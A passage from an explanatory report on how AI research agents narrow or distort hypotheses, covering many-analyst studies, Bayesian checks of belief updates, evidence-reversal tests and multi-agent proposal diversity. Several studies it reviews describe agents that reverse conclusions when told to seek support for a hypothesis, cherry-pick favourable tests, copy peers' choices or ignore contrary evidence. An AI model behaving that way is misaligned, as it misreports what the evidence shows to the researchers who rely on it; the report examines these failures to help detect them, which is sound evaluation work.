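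The persona changed the conclusions in all three datasets. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was higher with the most aggressive persona than with the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points in the survey data and 66 in the programming trial. Removing the rejected analyses narrowed the differences but didn't eliminate them. The choice of model also affected the results, especially in the referee data and the programming trial.

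Calling a hypothesis plausible or implausible had a modest effect, while telling an agent to find support for it had a large one. A researcher who mentions a favourite theory may therefore do little harm, but one who keeps asking for a better result could get a misleading analysis that still passes review. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the exact prompts along with the code and data.

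Balaji and colleagues' 204 AI analyses from this study show which choices mattered in the referee data. The researchers found 17 choices that arose in at least a quarter of the analyses and on which those analyses genuinely split, as measured by the effective number of options. The most influential was how to calculate the standard error. A statistical model based on the choices explained 49% of the variation in verdicts, but only 29% in analyses it had not been fitted to.

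### Six hypotheses about one financial market

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) examined which choices produce the spread in agents' estimates. They gave 150 Claude Code agents, 100 on Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Opus 4.6, about seven billion records of trades and prices for SPY, a fund that follows the S&P 500 share index. Each agent estimated the yearly change in six features of the market from 2015 to 2024. The experiment took about 25 hours and cost $1,558, while the human study it imitated took the equivalent of 27 years of work.

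| Feature of the market | Median change per year | Interquartile range (percentage points) | Most influential choice | Variance explained by that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency (how unpredictable price changes are) | −0.1% | 2.4 | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
| Quoted spread (the gap between buying and selling prices) | −6.2% | 0.4 | Logarithms or raw values | 88% |
| Realised spread (what dealers keep of that gap) | 4.8% | 5.3 | How to weight trades | 14% |
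| Volume | 5.8% | 10.7 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Volatility | 3.1% | 0.5 | Logarithms or raw values | 21% |
| Price impact (how far a trade moves the price) | −10.3% | 10.3 | Which measure to use | 62% |

Across the six hypotheses, the interquartile range was between 0.6 and 15 times the median standard error, and for four of them it was more than three times. A reader who saw only one agent's standard error would usually have badly underestimated the uncertainty.

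For three hypotheses, a single choice explained most of the variance. Agents that measured volume in dollars found a rise of 6.1% a year, and those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both can be correct, because higher share prices can raise the dollar value of trading even as fewer shares are traded. Stating this choice in the report would remove nearly all the apparent disagreement.

For the other three, no single choice explained more than 21% of the variance. But for volatility, the interquartile range fell from 0.54 to 0.12 or less among agents that made the same choice between logarithms and raw values. A few extreme estimates may account for most of the variance. If so, the 21% figure greatly understates how well that choice explains the disagreement between typical agents. Efficiency and realised spread had no such simple explanation, so a report on either would need to describe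 several choices.

The agents also shared habits that their spread could not show. All 150 fitted a trend line to the data, although the wording of the instructions may have encouraged this. None compared each period with the one before, as 58% of the human teams had done. To measure efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used one family of measures, and all the Opus agents used another.

Gao and Xiao then ran 35 Codex agents on OpenAI models, and 34 of them measured volume in shares. The Codex agents' interquartile range for volume was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 10.7 for the Claude agents. Someone who used only Codex would have concluded that the result was robust, even though almost none of the agents had tried the alternative. A narrow range is therefore reassuring only if the analyses differ in the choices that affect the result.

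In the next stage, each agent received written reviews from other agents and revised its work. Although 42% of the agents changed a measure, the spread stayed almost the same. The agents then read the five highest-rated reports, and the interquartile range fell by 80–99% within the families of measures on which they converged.

Most of this convergence seems to have come from copying. On efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used one type of measure switched to the type in the top reports. On volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars, and they gave no analytical reason. A developer who lets agents read one another's work before reporting the spread could therefore report far too little uncertainty. Distinguishing imitation from justified convergence through discussion is a separate question.

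### The same estimates with a different verdict

The spread discussed so far is in the estimates, but a tool also has to draw a conclusion from them. Alizadeh and colleagues measured the estimates and the conclusions separately. Claude Code and Codex each made 20 independent attempts to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 human teams had already analysed.

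Codex's methods were about as varied as those of a random sample of 20 human teams. Claude Code tried 1,058 analyses, nearly three times as many as Codex's 359. Most estimates from both agents and the human teams were not clearly different from zero.

In a further set of runs, the researchers told the agents to try other defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis.

| | Claude Code, neutral prompt | Claude Code, told to seek support | Codex, neutral prompt | Codex, told to seek support |
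|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates that clearly support the hypothesis | 19% | 26% | 23% | 25% |
| Runs that conclude in its favour | 10% | 90% | 15% | 25% |

The prompt reversed Claude Code's conclusions but hardly changed its estimates, so an evaluator who checked only the estimates would have missed nearly all of the prompt's effect. Someone who read only the conclusions would have thought the evidence had changed.

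The researchers also tested a milder prompt, which told the agent it was a social scientist who believes that immigration reduces support. Favourable conclusions rose from 2 to 5 out of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 out of 20 for Codex, but either rise could be due to chance. This fits Bertran and colleagues' finding that stating a belief matters much less than asking the agent to support it.

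Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's reversal mainly to missing decision rules. A decision rule sets in advance what counts as support, such as negative and significant effects on at least four of six outcomes. When told to seek support for the hypothesis, Claude Code left such a rule out of 12 of its 20 plans, and it concluded in the hypothesis's favour in at least 10 of those 12 runs.

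This explanation is probably incomplete. Under the neutral prompt, 9 of the 20 plans already lacked a rule, and only 2 of those runs found support. Since 18 runs found support under the other prompt, at least 6 of the 8 with a written rule must have done so. The researchers identified only 3 runs that had loosened a rule. A written rule is still worth requiring because it lets a reader check whether the conclusion follows from the estimates, but the agent may choose a lax rule or break it.

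People's conclusions can also differ from what their results support. Alizadeh and colleagues cite the original study of the 73 teams, in which the share of supportive tests explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions. An evaluator can check any report for this by giving a second person the estimates and the decision rule, without the conclusion, and comparing that person's verdict with the report's.

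### Asking an agent how robust its answer is

Asking an agent how much its answer would vary takes less compute than running a hundred analyses. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking works. They gave 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, to GPT-5.2-Codex, which answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

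The researchers repeated each analysis 100 times with small changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as renaming columns, adding irrelevant data or prefacing the question with an opinion. They then did the same with shuffled data. Shuffling each column separately destroys every real relationship, so a sound analysis should find none.

A supervising agent read each analysis and its code, then estimated how many of 100 reruns with slightly different but reasonable choices would give a more positive answer. If an analysis scored 70 and 20 of the 100 reruns scored higher, the correct estimate would be 20.

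The researchers compared the estimates with the actual results by rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.34 for the real data and 0.18 for the shuffled data. The supervising agent's estimates were therefore less informative on the shuffled data, where there was nothing to find and a false conclusion is most likely. Most of its estimates also fell between 30 and 70, even when nearly all or almost none of the reruns gave a more positive answer.

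Even 0.34 is weaker than it looks, because the supervising agent could see the original answer. On any one dataset, reruns exceed a score of 90 less often than a score of 40, so an agent that knew only the usual range of answers could rank them quite well. The agent was also asked only where one answer would fall among the reruns. It might be better at predicting how widely the reruns would vary, but this experiment didn't test that.

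Rewolinski and colleagues recommend actual reruns and two checks. The first is whether the average answer on the real data is significantly above 50. The second is how much the answers on the real and shuffled data overlap, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical distributions). The researchers chose 0.2 as the limit for this overlap.

Five of the 11 datasets passed both checks and five failed both. The remaining dataset, on class sizes in Californian schools, had an average answer of 55.8 but an overlap of 0.28, so the agent's "yes" was not clearly different from its response to noise. A dataset on mortgage lending had a lower average, 53.5, but passed because its overlap was only 0.10. For every dataset, at least one run answered yes, so a researcher who ran the agent once could have got a yes to any of the questions.

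The agent sometimes found strong relationships even in shuffled data. In some cases it misinterpreted statistical significance, and in others it tried several tests and relied on the most favourable result. Five runs were enough to classify most of the datasets, but the three most ambiguous needed far more. A team could therefore start with five runs and add more if the answers differ. The datasets were public, so the agent may have seen some of them in training. Other agents may also behave differently.

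### When the spread comes from bad analyses

One objection to all these studies is that some analysts make mistakes. If one of the ten ward analyses counted each patient twice, its estimate would widen the spread but add no information about the infections. A tool that reported this spread as uncertainty would make a sound result look doubtful.

Screening the analyses addresses part of the objection. Bertran and colleagues rejected a third of their analyses, and the rest still disagreed substantially. But their screening agent could see each analysis's results, so it might have been harsher on those with surprising conclusions.

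In a second part of *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao avoided this by judging the options before any agent calculated an alternative estimate. They took ten published papers, mostly on information systems. One agent listed the possible choices, and another rated each option by whether it had a theoretical justification, was statistically valid and added something new. Of 1,857 options, it rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. Gao and Xiao kept the questionable options but labelled them. A third agent then estimated combinations of the remaining options on the most important choices.

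Bad analyses did not explain all the spread. In two of the ten papers, none of the remaining combinations kept the published conclusion, meaning a statistically significant effect in the same direction. In every paper, the screening agent had rated the combination that overturned the result as valid.

The ratings are open to dispute. In three of the papers, the agent rejected the option the authors had used for their main result. Other specialists might agree with the authors, so a good report should show the spread with and without the disputed options. Gao and Xiao's later study of 324 finance papers did this for 251 claims. When they restored the authors' options, the average share of analyses supporting the claim rose only from 23% to 26%.

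Across the full set, an average of 68% of the analyses gave an effect in the published direction, but only 25% were also statistically significant by the study's standard. This doesn't mean that three quarters of the findings are false, because a real effect can lose significance if an analysis option adds noise or changes what the estimate measures. The agents also had to rebuild most of the datasets, and they reproduced only 42% of the original main estimates. When they reproduced the estimate, an average of 41% of the analyses supported the claim, compared with 14% when they didn't, so some of the apparent fragility may come from the agents' own errors.

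The share of supportive analyses also depends on how many versions of each analysis the evaluator includes. On the ward, five of the ten analyses find a clear rise. If an agent adds 15 minor variations that all count every positive test, the share becomes 20 out of 25, or 80%, with no new evidence. The report should therefore give the result under each option for every choice that matters, so that the team can see that the rise is clear only when the analysis counts patients without symptoms.

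## Telling premature consensus from justified agreement

Research is meant to narrow the range of hypotheses, so a fall in diversity is not a fault in itself. If the laboratory finds no bacteria in the ward's water, the infection-control team should give contaminated water less attention, and its effective number of hypotheses should fall. Consensus is premature when the range narrows more than the evidence justifies, so to detect it an evaluator has to work out how much narrowing the evidence supports.

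### Comparing a change in belief with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability that each hypothesis should have after a new piece of evidence:

new probability of hypothesis i = pᵢLᵢ / Σ pⱼLⱼ

Here pᵢ is the probability of hypothesis i before the evidence, and Lᵢ is its likelihood, the probability of the evidence if hypothesis i is true. The sum covers all the hypotheses and makes the new probabilities add up to 100%. The evaluator records the tool's probabilities before and after each piece of evidence and compares the change with the one this formula gives.

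Suppose the team considers four possible main causes of the infections: poor hand hygiene, contaminated water, a change in testing and a change in patient mix. Each starts at 25%. The team then finds that infections rose most on the shifts that used the least hand gel. This result is twice as likely if poor hand hygiene is the main cause as it is if any of the other three is. Hygiene's weight becomes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and each of the others stays at 0.25. Dividing by the total of 1.25 gives 40% for hygiene and 20% for each of the others.

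| | Hygiene | Each of the other three | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 25% | 25% | 4 |
| After it, by Bayes' rule | 40% | 20% | 3.8 |
| After it, in the tool's report | 85% | 5% | 1.8 |

The evidence justified losing very little variety, but the tool discarded more than half of it. Its report would be correct only if the result were 17 times as likely under hygiene as under the alternatives. Double counting could produce an error of this size. If the gel record appears in four documents and the tool counts each one as new evidence, a factor of 2 becomes 2⁴ = 16 and the probability of hygiene rises to 84%. That figure would be justified if the four documents reported independent results of the same strength.

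The logarithmic score measures how serious the error is, with lower scores being better. If the Bayesian probabilities are right, the expected score is 1.33 for a forecaster who reports them, 1.39 for one who ignores the evidence and stays at 25%, and 1.86 for the tool. Relative to 1.33, overreacting to this evidence therefore worsens the expected score about ten times as much as ignoring it does.

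The evaluator should compare all the probabilities, not just the effective number. A tool that raised the probability of contaminated water to 40% and left the others at 20% each would also have an effective number of 3.8, even though the evidence pointed to hygiene.

Evidence can also justify more variety. Suppose an assistant gives hygiene a 70% probability and the other three causes 10% each, and a new result is twice as likely under each of the others as under hygiene. The probability of hygiene should fall to 54%, and the effective number of hypotheses should rise from 2.6 to 3.3. An assistant whose effective number falls after every result, whichever cause the result supports, probably isn't responding to the evidence.

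Few agents keep the records that this comparison needs. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol that requires an agent to assign a probability to each new hypothesis and link every later change to a specific piece of evidence. An agent that only planned its work spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs. With the protocol, the agent sometimes abandoned hypotheses it had favoured and accepted ones it had doubted, so its first guesses did not determine its conclusions. The protocol shows which evidence changed a belief, but an evaluator still has to judge whether the change was the right size.

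### Who sets the likelihoods

The factor of two is the weak point of the Bayesian test. One specialist might argue that shifts with low gel use are also short of staff, so the result is only 1.5 times as likely under poor hygiene. Another might say four times. These estimates would put the probability of poor hygiene at 33% and 57%. The evaluator can collect several such estimates before the tool answers and object only if the tool reports a probability outside the range they imply. Here that would mean rejecting the tool's 85%, though a report of 50% would be acceptable.

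The tool can also supply its own likelihoods. Before revealing that a result occurred, the evaluator asks the tool how probable that result would be under each hypothesis, then checks whether its later probabilities follow from those answers. This detects inconsistency but not bad judgement. A tool that wrongly estimates the result to be 17 times as likely under the hygiene hypothesis, and then reports 85%, is still consistent.

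Artificial problems avoid disputes about likelihoods, because a program can choose one of four causes at random and generate results at exactly known rates. But an assistant that does well on these problems may not do well on a real hospital ward, where much of the difficulty is judging what a result means.

Exact likelihoods can't make up for a missing hypothesis, because a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Bisht and colleagues recall the case of Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 observed a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry. According to accepted theory, no periodic crystal could produce one, and other scientists were hostile to the finding for several years. The pattern came from a kind of crystal that is ordered but doesn't repeat, and Shechtman won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 29 years after his observation. Someone who had applied Bayes' rule perfectly to the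 crystal types then known would have stayed wrong. Evidence that is improbable under every hypothesis on the list is a warning sign that one is missing. The final probabilities don't show this, because Bayes' rule divides by the total probability of the evidence, so the evaluator should also look at that total.

### Narrowing without new evidence

An evaluator who can't determine the likelihoods can check whether the assistant's probabilities stay roughly the same when there is no new evidence, as they should. The assistant states its probabilities, then rereads its notes, edits its report or discusses the question with another copy of the same model, and states them again.

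Some changes can be legitimate, because further thought may reveal an arithmetic error or a contradiction that was already in the data. The tool should then be able to identify what it found. The direction of the changes also helps, since a decisive argument should move agents towards one answer, whereas the agents in Gao and Xiao's market study switched between dollars and shares in both directions.

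A related check works when there is new evidence but nobody knows its likelihoods, because a calibrated forecaster can't expect evidence to raise a probability on average. Suppose the pattern of gel use has a 60% chance of appearing if hygiene is the main cause and a 30% chance otherwise. With hygiene at 25%, the overall chance of seeing the pattern is 37.5%. Hygiene rises to 40% if the pattern appears and falls to 16% if it doesn't, so the average is 0.375 × 40% + 0.625 × 16% = 25%, the starting value. If an assistant's favourite hypothesis gains an average of ten percentage points per result across hundreds of questions, it either started too low or is rising too fast. An evaluator who has the outcomes can use them to tell which.

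### Changing the order of the evidence

Bayes' rule multiplies likelihoods, so the order of the evidence doesn't affect the final probabilities. Suppose four possible causes start with equal weight, a gel result doubles the weight of hygiene, and bacteria in a tap filter double the weight of contaminated water. In either order, the weights end up as 2, 2, 1 and 1, so hygiene and water should each have 33% and the other two causes 17% each. An assistant that ends with 60% for hygiene when the gel result comes first, and 60% for water when the filter result comes first, is giving too much weight to the explanation that the first result supported.

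The evaluator can present the same evidence in several random orders, using a fresh run each time, and measure how much the final probabilities vary. The baseline is the variation between runs that use the same order, since a model's answers differ from run to run. Each item must make sense wherever it appears, which rules out a note such as "we repeated the test because the first sample leaked". An assistant that reports 85% for hygiene in every order would pass whether or not the evidence supports that figure, so the test can reveal that early evidence has too much influence but can't show that the final confidence is justified.

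### Withdrawing and reversing the evidence

Planting contrary evidence tests whether a conclusion can change. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, did this with questions about single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in individual cells. From the 193 questions in one part of the BAISBench benchmark, they kept 18 that could be answered by calculating a simple statistic from the supplied data. They excluded another four because the data did not support the benchmark's answer.

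For each question, they prepared altered versions of the data:

- In the *null version*, they shuffled rows and renamed samples, which should leave the answer unchanged.
- In the *withdrawal version*, they removed the relevant evidence, for example by deleting the gene in question.
- In the *flip version*, they changed the data to support a different answer, for example by moving a gene's activity to another type of cell.

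They recalculated the statistic on every file to confirm that each edit had worked. They also removed traces that could reveal an edit, because in early trials one agent had detected a swap from a file name stored inside a compressed file.

Agents running on Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. Accuracy fell to 41% under a stricter test, which counted a correct answer only if the agent also changed that answer or flagged a problem when the evidence was missing, and followed the evidence when it was reversed.

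In one run, the researchers had deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data. The agent noticed the gene was missing but still chose it as the marker of a cell type because it was "the only option left". The benchmark gave this answer full marks, although the agent had reached it by elimination, which works only when somebody has supplied a closed list of options.

Prior knowledge seems to explain part of the result. When Zhang and Li hid the gene names in ten of the tasks, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently analyse the data, but in many runs they gave more weight to what they already knew about the genes.

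It can be reasonable to keep an answer after seeing contrary evidence. If a biologist is 99% sure of a fact and one dataset is ten times as likely under a rival claim, the odds fall from 99:1 to 99:10, and the biologist should still be 91% sure. An evaluator who sees only the final answer can't tell this biologist from someone who ignored the data. This objection applies less to Zhang and Li's questions, because the supplied data could be enough to answer them. For a question like the ward's, the evaluator should ask for probabilities and check that the favoured answer's probability falls, even if it remains the favourite.

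### What agents do with the evidence they gather

An agent's records can also show how it treats evidence. For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains. Some tasks mainly required the agent to carry out a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation. Others required it to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the metal ions in a solution by adding reagents and watching what happened.

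To study the reasoning, the researchers took a balanced sample of runs (626, according to their appendix) in which the agent had written out its thoughts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement and revision, then marked the links between them. The paper's best-known percentages come from this sample, not from all 25,000 runs. In 68% of the sampled runs, the agent ignored evidence it had collected. In 53% it stated a hypothesis that it never tested, and in 71% it never revised a belief. In 26% it revised a hypothesis in response to evidence against it, and in only 7% did it run several independent tests of one hypothesis.

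The researchers give examples of each failure. One agent worked out a molecule's structure and predicted a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured signal came from three. It noted the discrepancy and submitted the structure anyway. Another retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one, but guessed without consulting the list.

The differences between models make the headline figures harder to interpret:

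| Share of sampled runs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent collected evidence and never used it | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Contrary evidence led to a revised hypothesis | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Agent never revised a hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Agent left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Agent committed to a hypothesis without testing it | 5% | 10% | 11% |

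Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored evidence in the most runs but also revised its hypotheses in the most runs. A model can do both because a run counts as ignoring evidence if even one result goes unused. Stronger models gathered more evidence, which gave them more chances to leave some of it unused. Models ignored evidence most often in procedural tasks (82%) and least often in hypothesis-driven tasks (60%), where doing so matters most.

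The labelling rules probably raised the figure too. The labelling model was instructed to mark only links with explicit support in the text and to leave out any it was unsure of. An agent that used a result without mentioning it would therefore count as having ignored it. Three experts checked 25 of the labelled runs and agreed with the labels 95.7% of the time. But they mostly judged whether existing labels were correct, which is a better way to find wrong links than missing ones.

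The 26% figure also needs a baseline. If an agent's first hypothesis is right, no evidence should refute it, so a run without a revision is not a failure. The relevant figure is how often agents revised a hypothesis when the evidence contradicted it. The closest available measure is the share of runs with unresolved contradictions, which ranged from 8% to 24% depending on the model. The study is strong evidence that these agents often leave results unused and hypotheses untested, but weaker evidence on how often they settle on an answer too early. The row that measures early settling most directly has some of the lowest figures.

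Better instructions may not be enough to change this behaviour. The researchers gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run and let them continue. One or two steps improved results on some procedural tasks. On tasks that involved identifying molecules and ions, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole run. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle evidence better.

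### How communication can end a search too early

A group can settle on the wrong answer even if each member follows Bayes' rule. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed how in two papers from 2007 and 2010. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) describes his model, in which scientists repeatedly choose between two options, such as two medical treatments. Everyone knows that treatment A succeeds half the time. Treatment B is new and slightly better, with a success rate of 0.5 + ε, but nobody knows that yet. Each scientist uses whichever treatment currently seems better. The scientists then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of everyone they are connected to, as *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) explains.

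Early results can easily mislead scientists who are comparing two treatments. If the better treatment, B, works 51% of the time, a trial on ten patients has a 35% chance of producing four successes or fewer. When every scientist sees every result, a few unlucky trials can lead all of them to abandon B. Nobody tests B again, so no new result can correct the mistake. When the scientists have fewer connections, some never hear about the unlucky trials. They continue to test B, and their later results can lead the others to return to it. More communication can therefore make a community settle too early on the worse treatment.

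Later work suggests that this happens only under some conditions. Weatherall and O'Connor note that the chance of a correct consensus depends on the model's settings as well as the network, citing Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor's 2017 paper *In epistemic networks, is less really more?* The difficulty of the problem matters especially. If B worked 60% of the time instead of 51%, the chance of four or fewer successes in ten would drop from 35% to 17%.

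*Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) ran 10,000 simulations on each of several networks, including one based on records of real contacts that changed over time. The community reached a wrong consensus only in isolated cases, all on the harder problems in the network that connected everyone to everyone. Too little communication was also a problem, because random networks often split into groups with no contact between them, which kept the community as a whole from reaching the correct consensus.

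The scientists in the model also trust one another's results as much as their own. *Scientific Polarization* (2017) studies a version in which they treat other people's evidence as uncertain. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner say that philosophers commonly take such models to show, at best, how something could happen. Zollman's result is therefore a reason to check for this failure in a group of AI agents, but it can't show how common the failure is.

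The model also shows a gap in the Bayesian test. None of Zollman's scientists becomes more confident than the evidence justifies, so comparing their beliefs with Bayes' rule would miss the problem, which is their choice of what to test. A community that gives B a 45% chance of being better but never tries it again has narrowed its research much further than its beliefs. An evaluator should therefore record how an assistant divides both its tests and its probability among the hypotheses. If the assistant gives hygiene a 55% probability but proposes ten checks of hand-washing and none of the water, the team may never find out if hygiene is the wrong explanation.

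Premature consensus could be a worse problem for groups of AI agents than for Zollman's scientists, for two reasons. Agents in a discussion often exchange opinions, which add no evidence, rather than results as his scientists do. Language models also make correlated errors, unlike the independent bad luck of his scientists, so an agent that works alone may still make the same mistake as the others.

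### Groups of agents that write research proposals

The largest experiment on this question is *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026), which analysed more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 machine-learning topics. In most of the experiments, several copies of DeepSeek-V3 discussed a topic over several rounds and wrote one proposal together. The researchers repeated this 50 times per topic and calculated Vendi scores for the results. They compared five kinds of group by giving the agents different personas:

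| Group | Effective number of proposals | Overall quality (out of 10) | Workability (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior researchers without a leader | 8.08 | 7.88 | 7.95 |
| A senior leader with collaborators | 6.93 | 8.03 | 6.43 |
| A hierarchy of senior, mid-career and junior researchers | 6.08 | 8.32 | 6.43 |
| No assigned roles | 5.57 | 7.95 | 7.03 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 8.50 | 6.42 |

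The interdisciplinary experts produced the least varied proposals and the junior researchers the most varied. Chen and colleagues attribute this to authority. They found that collaborators opened with deferential phrases such as "building on" in about 61% of the sessions with a leader, and with an objection in fewer than 1%. In one neuroscience session, the leader assigned brain imaging to one collaborator and its limitations to another, and the final proposal recombined the leader's opening themes. In a leaderless session on causal reasoning, a junior persona asked how researchers can check their assumptions when they don't know the true causes, which nobody else had raised.

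Other results in the paper complicate this explanation. Groups with a leader had the second-highest effective number in the table. When the researchers removed all hierarchy, senior personas produced slightly more varied proposals than junior ones (3.02 against 2.89 per topic). Seniority alone therefore doesn't reduce variety, and Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to expertise combined with hierarchy.

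The gap between 8.08 and 4.65 also overstates the difference for a team working on one question. Those scores pool the proposals on all 20 topics, so they partly measure how different the topics looked from one another. Within a single topic, the average effective number was 2.76 for the junior groups and 2.20 for the interdisciplinary experts, a gap of 25% rather than 74%. Some of the per-topic figures are inconsistent. Groups with no assigned roles score 3.09 in one appendix, but a comparison in another implies about 1.7.

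The researchers checked their measures of variety against human judgement. Five doctoral students in AI saw pairs of proposal sets, without knowing which kind of group had written them, and chose the more varied set. The Vendi score agreed with the majority in 87% of the comparisons and the mean pairwise distance in 81%. This supports the claims about variety but not those about quality, because the quality scores came from DeepSeek-V3, the same model that wrote the proposals.

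Larger groups added little variety. As groups grew from three agents to seven, the effective number per topic rose by 7%, from 3.09 to 3.32. Chen and colleagues also divide this score by the number of agents and report a fall from 1.03 to 0.47. That ratio makes the result look worse than it is. Each group writes one proposal whatever its size, so there was no reason to expect the variety of 50 proposals to grow in proportion to group size.

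The evidence on communication is mixed. Chen and colleagues report that groups in open discussion converged early. Groups whose agents first wrote down their ideas privately began with more variety, and groups repeatedly divided into random subgroups kept up more critical exchanges. This resembles Zollman's result. But in a controlled comparison of the finished proposals, groups in which every agent saw the whole discussion were more varied than those that began with private writing (3.13 against 2.67 per topic). With junior personas, the difference almost vanished (2.24 against 2.20). GPT-5.1 produced the same order, with 2.82 for full visibility, 2.53 for private writing and 1.66 for the standard discussion. Developers therefore can't assume that restricting communication will make the final proposals more varied.

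Mixing different companies' models may help more. When DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 worked together as interdisciplinary experts, the effective number per topic rose from 2.20 to 2.94. With junior personas, the same mixture brought no gain in a test on five topics but a 24% gain in a test on all 20.

It is unclear whether the groups reached consensus prematurely. The agents ran no experiments, so no new results justified their convergence, and the differences between groups came from the personas and the rules of discussion. But a proposal isn't a statement of probability, and fifty groups that recommend similar projects may have recognised the best one. The interdisciplinary experts' proposals received the highest scores for quality, which supports that reading, but the lowest for workability, which counts against it. To find out, someone would have to carry out a sample of the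 proposals from each kind of group.

The study also shows that an evaluator can reach the wrong conclusion by watching a single discussion. Within a session, the agents' ideas settled around a common theme but spread further apart over the rounds. Across the 50 sessions on a topic, however, the final proposals were much alike. On the ward, one discussion might begin with hand hygiene and branch out into gel dispensers, staff training and night shifts. That would look like healthy exploration, but if the other 49 discussions also branch out from hand hygiene, none of the 50 will have considered the water.

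## Effects on researchers and on whole fields

Most diversity tests score the text a model writes. Researchers ignore some of that text and combine the rest with their own ideas, so a varied list from the tool may not leave them with a varied set of hypotheses. Suppose an assistant gives the infection-control team ten different causes for the rise in infections. If the team had already thought of all ten, it gains nothing. If it reads only the first two, it gains at most two. If the list looks so complete that the team cancels its own discussion, the team could end up with fewer hypotheses than it would have had without the tool. The assistant's list would get the same diversity score in all three cases.

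### Longer individual lists and a smaller pool

Suppose five researchers are working on the same question, and each has two hypotheses that none of the others share, so the group has ten. All five then consult the same assistant and replace their hypotheses with the four it proposes. Each researcher now has twice as many hypotheses and could truthfully report that the tool widened their thinking, but the group's total has fallen from ten to four.

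The pool shrank because the researchers dropped their own ideas. If each had kept both of their own and added the same two from the assistant, their lists would still have doubled, but the group's pool would have contained twelve ideas.

| | Before the tool | Tool's four replace their own | Tool's two join their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses per researcher | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Distinct hypotheses in the group | 10 | 4 | 12 |
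| Effective number in the group (Shannon entropy) | 10 | 4 | 8.9 |
| Variety between researchers (Rao's quadratic entropy) | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 |

In the last column, the number of distinct hypotheses rises but the effective number falls, because the two shared hypotheses fill half of the 20 places on the lists. The count is the better measure of whether anyone on the team has thought of the right answer, while the effective number better predicts how the team's tests will be spread across hypotheses. If each researcher picked one hypothesis at random from their own list to test, half the tests on average would go to the assistant's two suggestions.

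A smaller pool of hypotheses can also be an improvement. If the assistant's four hypotheses were among the original ten and the evidence already counted against the other six, the researchers were right to drop those six.

### An experiment that measures both effects

To find out what a tool does to its users, an evaluator needs an experiment on people. With 100 infection specialists and the ward's records, it could have six steps:

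1. Every specialist writes a list of hypotheses, with a probability for each, before seeing any AI output.
2. The evaluator randomly assigns half of them to work with the assistant for 30 minutes. The other half continue for 30 minutes with an ordinary literature search.
3. Every specialist writes a new list with new probabilities.
4. Judges who don't know who used the assistant decide which hypotheses are duplicates.
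5. The evaluator compares the length of the individual lists and the number of distinct hypotheses in each half's pool.
6. When the cause of the infections is known, the evaluator scores the probabilities.

Random assignment matters because specialists who choose to use an assistant may already differ from those who don't. The second group needs the extra 30 minutes because people often think of more hypotheses with more time. The first lists show whether users added the assistant's ideas to their own or replaced their own with them.

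Writing a list first could protect variety, since people may hold on to ideas they have written down. In everyday work, a researcher might open the assistant before thinking about the question. The evaluator could therefore have some specialists in each half skip the initial list, and check whether their final lists overlap more.

The pooled result needs more care than the individual one because the experiment produces 100 individual lists but only two pools, and two pools of 50 people would differ somewhat by chance. The evaluator can randomly split the 100 specialists in half thousands of times and count how often the pools differ by at least as much as the real ones did. Even a clear difference would apply to only one question, and the variety of models' answers differs greatly between topics, so the experiment should cover several questions.

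Scoring each person's probabilities separately can also miss an effect on the group. If the specialists all copy their answers from one assistant, they all make the same mistakes, even if each person's Brier score is no worse than before. The evaluator should also report how often the specialists are all wrong on the same question.

### Evidence from story writing

In an early experiment, reported in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser studied how access to generative AI affected fiction writing. The writers' stories were rated more creative but were more similar to one another, according to Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*.

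This experiment shows that individual and collective effects can go in opposite directions, but it is weak evidence of their size in science. Evidence sometimes gives scientists good reason to converge, but it could not justify writers in converging on one plot, because a story has no correct answer. The experiment also predates today's assistants.

### Personalised research ideas

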